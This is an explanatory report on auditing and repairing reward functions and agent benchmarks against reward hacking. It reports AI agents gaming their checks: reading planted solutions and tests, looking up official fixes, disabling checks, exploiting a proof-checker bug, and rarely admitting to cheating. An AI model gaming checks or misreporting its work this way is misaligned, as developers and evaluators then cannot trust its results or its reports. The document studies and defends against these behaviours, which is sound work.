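A range audit lists every counter, cap and ending rule in the reward pipeline, then compares what the code can handle with what an agent could achieve. For the walking robot from the first section, the list would include the counter that stops at 15 and the clipping of rewards to between −1 and 1. The auditor then works out the best return for each way the episode can end:

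| Ending | Best return the designer intended | Best return the code gives |
|---|---|---|
| Touches the target | 20 | 8 |
| Falls | 9 | 9 |
| Runs out of time | 9 | 9 |

The code gives 1 point for each of the first nine metres and −1 for the last, so the robot gets its lowest reward for the metre that completes the task. Auditing the code reveals this before the robot starts moving.

When nobody knows how well an agent could play, the auditor can estimate the maximum score by multiplying the highest plausible scoring rate by the longest possible episode. For example, an Atari agent that acts 15 times a second and collects 500 points every ten actions would earn 225,000 points in 5 minutes and 1.35 million in 30. A six-digit counter can hold the first score but not the second, so the auditor has to repeat the audit whenever someone changes a limit.

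An audit needs the full definition of the task, which published papers often leave out. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined ten papers on training self-driving cars. Only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. For the other nine, the researchers had to get the missing details from the papers' authors.

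Software can do some of the reading. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents BenchGuard, which uses language models to look for contradictions between the parts of a test task and also runs a set of fixed checks. But some loopholes depend on how the environment behaves. The scoring rule in CoastRunners, for instance, looks harmless unless you know how soon the targets reappear.

### What a formal proof can add

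A range audit depends on someone's estimate of what an agent can do, but formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every possible run. If each step adds at most M points and an episode has at most T steps, the total can't exceed M × T, and proof software can check that the code enforces both limits. For a small environment, a program called a model checker can examine every state and calculate the highest return any policy could achieve.

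Researchers have more often applied such tools to trained agents than to rewards. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) combines a trained policy with a model of its environment and uses the model checker Storm to test whether the policy meets a stated requirement. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021) does something similar with the model checker PRISM. Either tool could show that a trained robot crashes too often, but someone has to specify the limit on crashes separately, and the check doesn't show whether the reward encouraged them.

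*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to checking the reward itself. It outlines a way to use the proof language Lean to prove that a reward learned from people's preferences satisfies the axioms of utility theory. These axioms require preferences to be consistent, so a reward that consistently ranks crashing above reaching the goal could still pass. For coding tasks, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) mentions SpecGuard, a system that proves some tasks are broken before any agent attempts them.

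Agents have also found loopholes when a formal verifier supplies the reward. In *Re:Form* (2025), a language model wrote specifications, which are precise statements of what a program does, and earned reward if a verifier confirmed that the program satisfied them. The model learned to write specifications so weak that the program satisfied them trivially. A specification such as "this function returns a number" may be provably true but useless. The checking software can also contain bugs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to prove theorems, exploited a bug in a version of the proof checker Lean.

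### Policies that ought to score badly

A degenerate policy is a trivial behaviour that a designer uses to test a reward. Four are worth trying in almost any task: do nothing, quit immediately, stall until the time limit, and repeat one rewarded action. Each should score lower than a mediocre attempt at the intended task.

The table applies this test to four versions of the driving robot's reward. The robot earns 10 points for touching the target and loses 5 for hitting the wall after 2 steps. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, and a mediocre driver needs 60 steps to reach the target. In the last version, touching the target doesn't end the episode and earns the robot 10 points every time.

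| Policy | −1 per step | 0 per step | +1 per step | 0 per step, repeated touches pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre drive | −50 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Quit by crashing | −7 | −5 | −3 | −5 |
| Do nothing until the limit | −200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Touch the target every two steps | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | 710 |

The only version that passes has no step reward and rewards the agent only once. Quitting earns the most reward in the first version, waiting in the third and repetition in the fourth.

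The honest attempt has to be mediocre because a reward can rank an expert's drive above a crash but a beginner's slow drive below it, as in the earlier example of the driving robot. *SpecRL* (2026) describes the same problem in training models to write specifications. An empty specification that passes the verifier can outscore a serious attempt that fails, so the program gives empty specifications a reward of zero.

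The driving robot can stall by doing nothing, but the simulated humanoid falls over if it does nothing, so the designer would need a policy that can keep its balance to discover that standing still earns 5,000 points. These tests also miss exploits that combine several behaviours, such as looping for most of a race and then crossing the finish line. They are still worth running first because most take only minutes to write.

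Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran two trivial agents on τ-bench, a standard set of test tasks in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent should refuse these, leaving the database unchanged, so the scoring program counts an unchanged database as a success.

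| Agent | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data it can | 40% | 9.6% |

An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks, while the agent that did nothing passed 38%. The second trivial agent scored slightly higher because a few tasks only required certain text to appear in the reply. If a developer used these scores as rewards, an agent that passed fewer than 38% of the airline tasks could increase its reward by doing nothing.

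In their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask developers to publish the results of trivial agents and to investigate odd patterns in trial runs, such as agents that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones. They applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. In seven, agents could pass without the ability the benchmark was meant to test, or fail despite having it, and in seven the scoring could misjudge an agent's work. All ten had gaps in their reporting.

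A suspiciously good result exposed a fault in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. Agents succeeded at one kind of attack in every trial run. They could directly reach a server that should have been reachable only through the website. Closing this shortcut lowered their success rate by 10%.

### Ranking a few runs by hand

People find it hard to score a drive, but they can often say which of two drives was better. A designer can therefore describe a few drives, ask people to rank them, and check that the reward ranks them the same way. This requires no training or simulator, as long as someone can calculate each drive's return.

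Knox and colleagues applied this test to the rewards in ten published papers on self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination, and assumed that anyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both returns for nine of the papers, and seven of those nine rewards gave the crashing car the higher return.

The other two rewards passed this test, but ranking alone doesn't show how much risk a reward accepts. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated how often a trip would have to succeed before the reward treated driving and staying parked as equally good. If G is the return and p is the probability of success, this happens when

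G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash).

Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip scores 100, a crash halfway scores −50 and staying parked scores 0. The reward ranks the three correctly, but p, the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average score, is only one third. At that rate there are two crashes for every successful trip, or one crash every 10 kilometres, and any car that did slightly better would score higher by driving than by staying parked. For a threshold of one crash per million kilometres, a crash would have to score about −10 million.

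Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States and still be acceptable. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Knox and colleagues accept that a huge crash penalty can teach an unskilled agent never to drive. To avoid this, they suggest starting from a competent policy or raising the penalty gradually during training. They argue that the true reward should describe the task and shouldn't depend on how well the current agent performs.

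The same method can test a suspicious run from a trained agent. The designer edits the record to remove the bad behaviour, changes as little else as possible and recalculates the return. Suppose a walking robot scores 14 in a run where it steps back and forth over a line, and 10 with those steps removed. The stepping raised the return by 4, so the reward function encourages it. If the edited run scores higher, the agent has probably just failed to learn better behaviour.

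These comparisons are two of the paper's eight sanity checks. Another is to look for shaping rewards that the designer hasn't separated from the true reward. Of 19 papers on self-driving, 13 clearly used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying in the centre of its lane. These included eight of the ten papers that the researchers studied most closely, and none of the eight stated which rewards were shaping and which measured the true goal.

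Another check is whether the designer tuned the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved well. All eight research teams that described their process had done this. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in these papers, and think tuning may have removed any that existed. But a reward tuned on short training runs with one algorithm may fail when another algorithm trains for longer.

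Ranking can test only the runs that someone thinks to compare. Probably nobody would have thought to include a run that braked an aircraft so hard that the recorded force overflowed to almost zero.

### Letting an agent search for exploits

An optimiser tries behaviours that people wouldn't imagine, so designers can use one to look for loopholes. They can train an agent on the reward for longer than they need to and watch its highest-scoring runs. With a language model, they can skip the training and ask it to get a high score without doing the task.

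*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for loopholes in benchmarks. The agent works out how a benchmark computes its scores, checks it for eight kinds of flaw, then writes an exploit and runs it. The exploit must go through the benchmark's normal entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model being tested.

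BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The most damaging flaws were usually failures to separate the agent from the scoring software, which let the agent's code influence the results. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of the damage, since one flaw that affects every task can make the whole benchmark worthless.

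Three other audits in 2026 counted faulty tasks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) used AI attackers on command-line tasks for agents. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to inspect tasks for mistakes of any kind. Rajan asked language models to write incorrect bug fixes that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs.

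| Audit | Tasks examined | Share with a fault | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hardening Agent Benchmarks* | 1,968 | 16% | An agent can pass by cheating |
| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues | 34,285 | 25.7% | Any major mistake, including rejecting correct work |
| Rajan, weaker attacker | 49 | 22.4% | The tests accept a fix that behaves differently from the real one |
| Rajan, stronger attacker | 49 | 57.8% | The same |

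The two attackers in Rajan's audit, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were given the same tasks and instructions. The hit rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and a benchmark that a weak attacker fails to break may still have many loopholes. Repeating the search also finds more of them. The stronger attacker broke 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks in each of three runs, but 35 across all three. The tasks came from only two software projects, so the percentages may not hold for the rest of the collection.

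#### False alarms

An attacker asked for a wrong answer sometimes gives the right one. Rajan ran every supposed exploit that passed the tests and compared its behaviour with that of the real fix. When the stronger attacker hadn't seen any of the real fix, 31% of its supposed exploits that passed turned out to be the real fix. For a small bug, the shortest program that passes the tests may be the correct one. Without this comparison, the weaker attacker's hit rate would have appeared to be 28.6% instead of 22.4%.

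A fix that behaves differently from the real one isn't necessarily wrong, because the bug report may leave some behaviour open. The stronger attacker's fixes behaved differently from the real ones in 57.8% of tasks, but they differed on a case described in the report in only 21.8%. The 21.8% figure is better evidence that the tests reward wrong fixes, although it may miss mistakes in cases the report didn't mention.

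The audit by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues also raised some false alarms. Human reviewers checked 56 of its major findings and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% if partly correct findings count. The researchers compared the findings for one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, with 21 faults that its maintainers had repaired independently. The auditor found 14 of these faults, and 58% of its 24 findings matched a repair. Some of the others were real faults that the maintainers hadn't repaired, so 58% understates the auditor's accuracy.

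A developer also needs to know how often a loophole has affected training. Rajan examined 873 successful attempts from the data used to train an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4% of them, the fix differed from the real one on a case that the task described. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 attempts to be wrong fixes. It judged most of the other differences harmless, such as changes in formatting. Two further model reviews put the range at 6.4 to 10.5%, but no person checked the labels. Even so, the attackers' hit rates are a poor guide to how much of the training data is wrong, because they measure what a determined attacker can do, whereas this data came from agents trying to fix the bug.

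### Warning signs in training logs

An audit before training can't predict which loophole an agent will learn to use, so developers also need to monitor training. Many faults show up in the rewards and episode lengths, but most of these signs can also have harmless causes.

| Change in the log | Innocent explanation | Possible fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme reward | A rare event in the task | An overflow | The range found in the audit |
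| Returns gather at one value | The agent has mastered the task | A cap, or an agent that stands still | The best return an honest agent could get |
| Episodes get shorter | The agent finishes faster | It quits early | How often it reaches the goal |
| Episodes get longer | It fails less often | It stalls or loops | Progress measured separately from reward |
| More episodes hit the limit | It survives longer, or the tasks got harder | It avoids being marked wrong | Whether this happens mainly on hard tasks |

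The program should log rewards before clipping, because clipping hides overflows. A fixed threshold, such as the −1,000 that Toromanoff and colleagues suggest for Atari games, catches many overflows, but the range audit gives a better threshold. If the audit shows that a task can't produce a reward outside −5 to 10, a single reward of −11 means something is wrong with the code or the audit.

Averages can hide the other signs. If half of a robot's episodes end after 20 steps and half reach the limit of 1,000, the average length is 510, though no episode was close to that length. A developer who plots the whole distribution will see two groups and can watch an example from each. Logging the reason for every ending also helps, because a rise in falls and a rise in truncations can cancel out in the average length.

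The clearest sign of a loophole is a reward that holds steady while an independent measure of success falls. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers trained a language model on mathematics problems, using several kinds of checker to mark its answers. At regular intervals, they also had GPT-4o grade the model's answers to 1,000 training questions. When the checker was a small language model, the training reward and GPT-4o's grades diverged after about 450 rounds of training, and the grades fell steeply towards the end. With the other checkers, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades throughout. A second grader can make mistakes too, but an agent trained only against the first has had no practice at exploiting them.

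Reward logs can't reveal a hack that fails. To find useful training tasks, Gui picked those where a model's reward varied most between attempts. The records of these attempts showed that the models were searching the project's files and history for the official fix. In later tests Gui removed anything that would give the answer away, but nearly every model still went looking for it. Most began honestly and started searching when they got stuck.

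*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, found apparent exploit attempts in 13.8% of 1,300 runs and clear exploits in the work submitted in 10.2% of them. None of these exploits earned any reward, so they could not be detected from the scores. The true rates may be higher, because the figures include only exploits that left evidence in the record or set off an alarm.

### Planting loopholes that can be watched

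Researchers who search records for cheating can't be sure how much they have missed or misread. A hack-verifiable environment reduces this uncertainty by including loopholes that the designer planted and can monitor. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) defines each planted hack as a function h(obs, a), which equals 1 if taking action a after observation obs triggers the hack, and 0 otherwise. The program can evaluate this function at every step, so no judge has to interpret the agent's behaviour.

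In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the idea to 89 programming and computing tasks. They gave each task an extra folder containing the official solution and the tests, as if someone had left them there by accident. Software recorded every time the agent opened one of these files. They ran five models on every task with five different instructions, and 2,183 of the 2,225 runs finished.

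The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model opened the planted files:

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told there may be a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
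| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The rate across all runs was 16.4%, but this average depends on the mix of instructions. The rate was 36% without a warning and 4% when the instructions named the folder. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning in the second column the most realistic case, because developers can't name a loophole they don't know about. That warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with it than without any warning.

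With the general warning, models opened the files more often in harder tasks. In half of the runs that included a hack, the first one came in the opening quarter. This differs from Gui's finding that models usually tried an honest approach first. The reason may be that an agent can find a visible folder as soon as it lists its files, while an answer buried in a project's history takes effort to find.

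Roth and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the software detects only the two planted hacks, reading the solution and reading the tests. An agent that deceived the scoring program in some other way would count as honest. They also ran four of the models on two other tests of reward hacking. The models hacked 78 to 100% of the tasks in the first, where passing requires breaking the task's own rules, and at most 2% in the second. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but hacked least in the first test, so a model's rate for one kind of hack doesn't predict its rate for another.

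The rates are lower bounds on how often agents take shortcuts, but a recorded hack isn't always an attempt to deceive. The software detects that an agent opened a file, which doesn't prove that the agent copied the answer. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them, so an agent with no other warning could take them for reference material. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The runs with an explicit ban are easier to interpret. In one of them, GLM-5.2 noted that the ban covered reading the files and considered whether running them was allowed.

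## Repairing and checking a reward pipeline before deployment

A developer who finds a loophole usually has to change the reward or the rule for ending an episode, and either change can open a new loophole. Suppose a simulated walking robot trains in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. Early on it flails, and its penalties exceed its rewards by 0.8 points per step. A fall subtracts 10 points and ends the episode. Flailing for all 1,000 steps gives a return of −800, while falling at step 20 gives −16 − 10 = −26, so the robot learns to fall.

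### Three repairs for a robot that learns to fall

The developer could raise the penalty for a fall to 785, set every negative step total to zero, or add a bonus of 1 point per step. The table compares these repairs, assuming that standing still scores −0.1 points per step and walking well scores 0.5. It ignores discounting and includes a robot that walks well for half the episode and then falls.

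| Behaviour | Original reward | Fall penalty of 785 | Negative steps set to zero | Bonus of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flail for 1,000 steps | −800 | −800 | 0 | 200 |
| Fall at step 20 | −26 | −801 | −10 | −6 |
| Stand still for 1,000 steps | −100 | −100 | 0 | 900 |
| Walk for 500 steps, then fall | 240 | −535 | 240 | 740 |
| Walk for 1,000 steps | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |

All three repairs make an early fall score less than flailing to the limit. But with the larger penalty or the bonus, standing still scores more than the unfinished walk. A robot that is still learning to walk falls often, so it may learn to stand still instead.

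The fall penalty needed also depends on the other settings. Without discounting, the penalty must exceed 0.8 × (1,000 − 20) = 784 to deter a fall at step 20. If the robot flails harder and loses 2 points per step, the threshold rises to 1,960. With γ at 0.99 and the original loss of 0.8, a penalty of about 79 is enough, because losses hundreds of steps away add little to the discounted total. With γ at 0.999, the threshold is about 500, or about 800 if the learner bootstraps at the step limit.

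*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes the same caution in a robot that has to cross stepping stones and balance beams. When trained from scratch, the robot tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. Developers often solve this with a reward for approaching a target position, but this robot could not track its position.

Some developers avoid choosing a penalty by hand. *AGILE* (2026), a training workflow for humanoid robots, sets the penalty for a bad ending from the learner's estimate of future reward. On a robot learning to stand up, this led to fewer bad endings than a hand-tuned penalty, and the results varied less across five training runs. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) proposes using a deliberately low value after a failure instead of zero. In its pendulum task, which had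 only negative rewards, no algorithm that used zero learned the best policy. The zero made failing look better than continuing, so the agents kept failing in the same way.

Clipping negative totals to zero, as legged_gym does, gives flailing and standing the same score. The code has to subtract the fall penalty after clipping, because otherwise falling at step 20 returns 0, the same as surviving.

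A survival bonus is a common repair. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) recommended either a bonus or a fall penalty, and warned that researchers paid too little attention to the danger of combining negative rewards with early endings. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, uses a constant bonus to keep the total reward positive.

A reward added to discourage standing still also needs testing. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), a robot in a maze loses 0.5 points for touching a wall, which it could avoid by not moving. To discourage this, it earns 0.02 points for each step in which it moves forward faster than 5 centimetres per second. But it could earn this bonus by walking in a small circle. The penalty for turning at one radian per second is only 0.005 points per step, which leaves 0.015 per step,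 or 15 points over 1,000 steps. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, so the loophole is probably harmless in this maze, but it could matter in much longer episodes.

A penalty can also interact badly with a separate safety feature. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) trains a robot with a method that scales down the reward when the robot breaks a safety limit. The robot receives

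(1 − δ)(r⁺ − λψ),

where r⁺ is the reward for the task, ψ is a quantity to keep low, such as motor power, and λ is its weight. The method raises δ, a probability of termination, when the robot breaks a limit. Suppose r⁺ is 1 and λψ is 3. The robot loses 2 points on an ordinary step, but only 1 point if it breaks a limit and δ rises to 0.5. To remove this incentive, the developers replaced each penalty with a reward that can't go below zero. They pay the robot for using little power, for example, instead of charging it for using a lot.

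Every repair therefore needs a new test. After raising the fall penalty or adding a bonus, the developer has to check that a clumsy walk still scores more than standing still. If the developer sets negative totals to zero, as legged_gym does, they have to check for violent movements hidden among good steps.

### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks should come first. They also make the later ones more reliable, since an overflowing counter or a wrong ending flag can make every score meaningless. For the walking robot, the order and pass conditions could be:

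| Check | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| 1. Numerical ranges | Every variable can hold the largest and smallest totals possible, and every logged reward is within the calculated range |
| 2. Ending flags | A scripted fall sets `terminated`, a scripted run to the limit sets `truncated`, and both final rewards match a calculation by hand |
| 3. Degenerate policies | Falling at once scores less than flailing to the limit, and standing still scores less than the unfinished walk |
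| 4. Short adversarial run | No agent outscores a smooth walker while doing worse on distance, falls or motor load |
| 5. Top-scoring episodes | A person watches the 20 best episodes and sees the robot walk properly in all of them |
| 6. Rerun | After any change to the limit, reward or simulator, the new version passes checks 1 to 5 |

The ending flags need their own test because similar environments treat the last step differently. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that on the step that ends in failure, the simulated four-legged robot Go1 gets a reward of 0, HalfCheetah gets a penalty of 1 point, and Ant still gets its usual survival bonus of 1 point, minus that step's penalties. *Light-Loco-Parkour* ends an episode if a joint turns faster than 50 radians per second, and treats this as a truncation because the limit guards against numerical errors in the simulator. If it were a termination,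 a robot whose expected return was negative could gain by spinning a joint past the limit.

The third check needs both comparisons. The comparison with flailing reveals the fault in the original reward. Comparing only the unfinished walk, which scores 240, with the early fall, which scores −26, would miss it. The larger penalty and the bonus both fail the comparison with standing still.

Setting negative step totals to zero passes the third check but could fail the fourth. A robot that alternates between steps worth 2 and −1.5 points has a true total of 250. With negative steps set to zero, it scores 1,000, twice as much as the smooth walker.

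Watching 20 episodes takes little time but can miss rare tricks. If a trick appears in one in ten of the top-scoring episodes, a random sample of 20 of them has an 88% chance of including it, but the chance falls to 18% if the trick appears in only one in a hundred.

The rerun matters because a repair may stop working when something else changes. If the developer doubles the robot's limit to 2,000 steps, the undiscounted fall penalty has to exceed 1,584, so a penalty of 785 is no longer enough. Towers and colleagues describe a Gymnasium convention of giving an environment a new version number whenever its behaviour changes. A developer can record which version passed the checks, along with settings outside the environment, such as the discount factor and the library defaults that Castro examined.

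The first three checks take little computing time. The adversarial run takes about as much as a short training run, and repeating all the checks after each change can delay a project. Researchers have found real faults in benchmarks using trivial agents and adversarial searches, but they don't seem to have measured whether these checks reduce failures after deployment, or compared this order of checks with another. The case for range checks and reruns is based mostly on arithmetic and individual bugs.

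### Limits and resets that disappear after training

A reward can pass every check and still produce a robot that fails in use, because training may include a time limit or resets that the real job doesn't have.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained a four-legged robot to reach a target within six seconds. The robot earned the main reward only for being close to the target at the end of the episode. If the rewarded period was too short, it learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. The simulation reset before the robot could crash, but a real robot would have crashed. The researchers rewarded the robot throughout the last second, long enough to make it stop and stand steadily.

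The robot also learned to wait and then run to the target, because discounting made later penalties count less. Suppose the journey takes 50 steps, with a penalty of 1 point per step and γ at 0.99. Discounted to the start of the episode, the penalties total 39.5 points if the robot leaves immediately but only 5.3 if it waits 200 steps. Rudin and colleagues added a penalty of 1 for moving slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. A robot can avoid this penalty by creeping along slightly faster, so the repair also needs testing.

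The policy received the time remaining before a six-second deadline as an input, but continuous walking has no deadline. Rudin and colleagues therefore held this input constant and kept the target three metres ahead of the robot. The robot could walk continuously this way without having trained for it, and a smaller constant made it walk faster. If the input had kept counting down below zero, the policy would have received values that never occurred in training.

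Resets hide another weakness by returning the robot to a convenient pose. Reda and colleagues trained a two-legged walker that always started in nearly the same pose, then tested it from other poses:

| Range of starting joint angles in the test | Trained from one pose | Trained on the same range as the test |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2,459 | 2,459 |
| 30% of the joints' limits | 644 | 2,359 |
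| The joints' full limits | 10 | 585 |

A deployed robot has to continue from whatever pose a stumble leaves it in. Training from more varied poses helps but makes the task harder to learn. The developer can test how well the robot recovers by pushing it repeatedly in one long simulation run without resets.

Ending rules also don't protect the machine after training. In simulation, an episode can end before a foot collision does any damage. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes a controller for an exoskeleton worn by patients, notes that such rules do not replace strict safety guarantees while the machine is running.

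A reset usually sets counters back to zero, so a short episode can't reveal what happens after months of use. At 50 steps per second, a 1,000-step episode lasts 20 seconds. A 16-bit step counter with a maximum of 65,535 wraps after about 22 minutes, and a 32-bit counter of milliseconds wraps after about 50 days. A clock that adds 0.02 seconds per step in 32-bit floating point stops when it reads 524,288 seconds, or about six days, because the next number the format can represent is so far away that the sum rounds back to the same value. Some walking policies take as an input how far the robot is through its stride, and this input would freeze if software calculated it from the stopped clock.

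Published examples of learned controllers failing this way are hard to find, so the risk is inferred mainly from arithmetic. A developer can test for it quickly by setting the counter just below its limit and running the robot for a minute, instead of waiting weeks for the counter to get there.

### How the developers of Maco-RL repaired their training

In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to fix software, operate a computer terminal, do office work and build new software features. In an early run, agents obtained existing solutions in 12.3% of all attempts at feature-building tasks, and in 42.8% of the attempts that earned a reward. They found these in places such as leftover build files and installed copies of the software. On bug-fixing tasks, some agents looked up the official fix in the project's history.

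The developers removed the sources they had identified. They also isolated the protected test files and restored them before scoring, so agents couldn't change the tests. They didn't measure the effect of each safeguard separately.

They also set different rewards for different endings. In the table, r is the reward the work would normally earn.

| Ending | Office tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
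| Agent finishes | r | r |
| Agent exceeds its time, step or token limit | 0 | 0.8r |
| Server or other infrastructure fails | Left out of training | Left out of training |

Under these rules, an agent can't increase its reward by running over the limit. Except in the office tasks, the program still tests the unfinished work, so a correct solution earns most of its reward and a failed one earns nothing.

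Leaving out infrastructure failures works like overlong filtering. Scoring server crashes as zero would penalise agents for failures they did not cause and inflate the advantage of the other attempts at the same task.

The office tasks needed several rounds of repair. Software and a language model graded the agents' work, but the grading was too lenient towards malformed commands. One attempt earned the full reward of 1 although the software had rejected 90 commands over 144 turns. Two training steps later, every office attempt used for training contained rejected commands, and the reward then collapsed. The developers returned to an earlier saved version of the model each time the problem came back:

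| Restarted from step | New safeguard | Next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Deduct 0.1 points per malformed command, but never go below zero | Step 146 |
| 130 | Cut the limits from 128,000 to 64,000 tokens and from 150 to 50 turns | Step 187 |
| 170 | End the attempt with zero reward at the first malformed command | None by step 270 |

The floor at zero may explain why the first safeguard wasn't enough. An attempt worth 1 point lost everything after ten malformed commands, so further mistakes carried no penalty. Ending the attempt at the first mistake prevented these unpenalized mistakes.

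The last restart ran for 100 steps without a collapse, compared with 76 and 57 steps before the previous two failures. This is encouraging, but the difference is too small to show that the problem is permanently fixed. Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier safeguards when they added new ones, so it is also unclear whether the last one would have worked alone. The three restarts discarded 60 training steps in total, a loss that earlier checks of the grading program might have prevented.

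### Official guidance on cheating in agent tests

Government bodies have given more advice on testing finished agents than on designing the rewards that train them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published practical advice on testing in December 2025. In its overview, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a test should measure and how it works in practice, in a way that invalidates the result.

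CAISI searched its old test records for successful solutions that depended on cheating. It found them in at least 0.3% of records for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and 4.8% for its version of CVE-Bench. In CVE-Bench, agents crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of using the intended weakness. For SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of records contained solutions taken from newer code, and at least 0.2% contained ones that disabled a check.

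CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends removing leaked solutions, protecting the files used in scoring and adding tests the agent can't see. Evaluators should also state the rules clearly and fail any attempt that breaks them. Restrictions can also block legitimate work. CAISI now runs coding tests without internet access, but some cybersecurity tasks need software from the internet, so it allows downloads from selected sites. Its old CVE-Bench rule banned agents from looking up any more details about a vulnerability, but the new rule lets them download and inspect the target program's source code, as human researchers often do.

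CAISI uses language models to review records because reading every one by hand takes too long and spot checks can miss rare cheating. It gives several reviewers the intended solution and examples of what counts as cheating, then combines their judgments. People also confirmed each successful instance of cheating in CAISI's published examples. Clearer rules for the agents reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

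Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined in its hacking tests tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates include failed attempts, so they aren't comparable with CAISI's figures.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI manually reviews the records behind its published capability results and says this delays the results.

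More general guidance is also in development. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for designing tests of many kinds of AI system, with comments open until 6 October. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover tests of agents and refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, among other sources.
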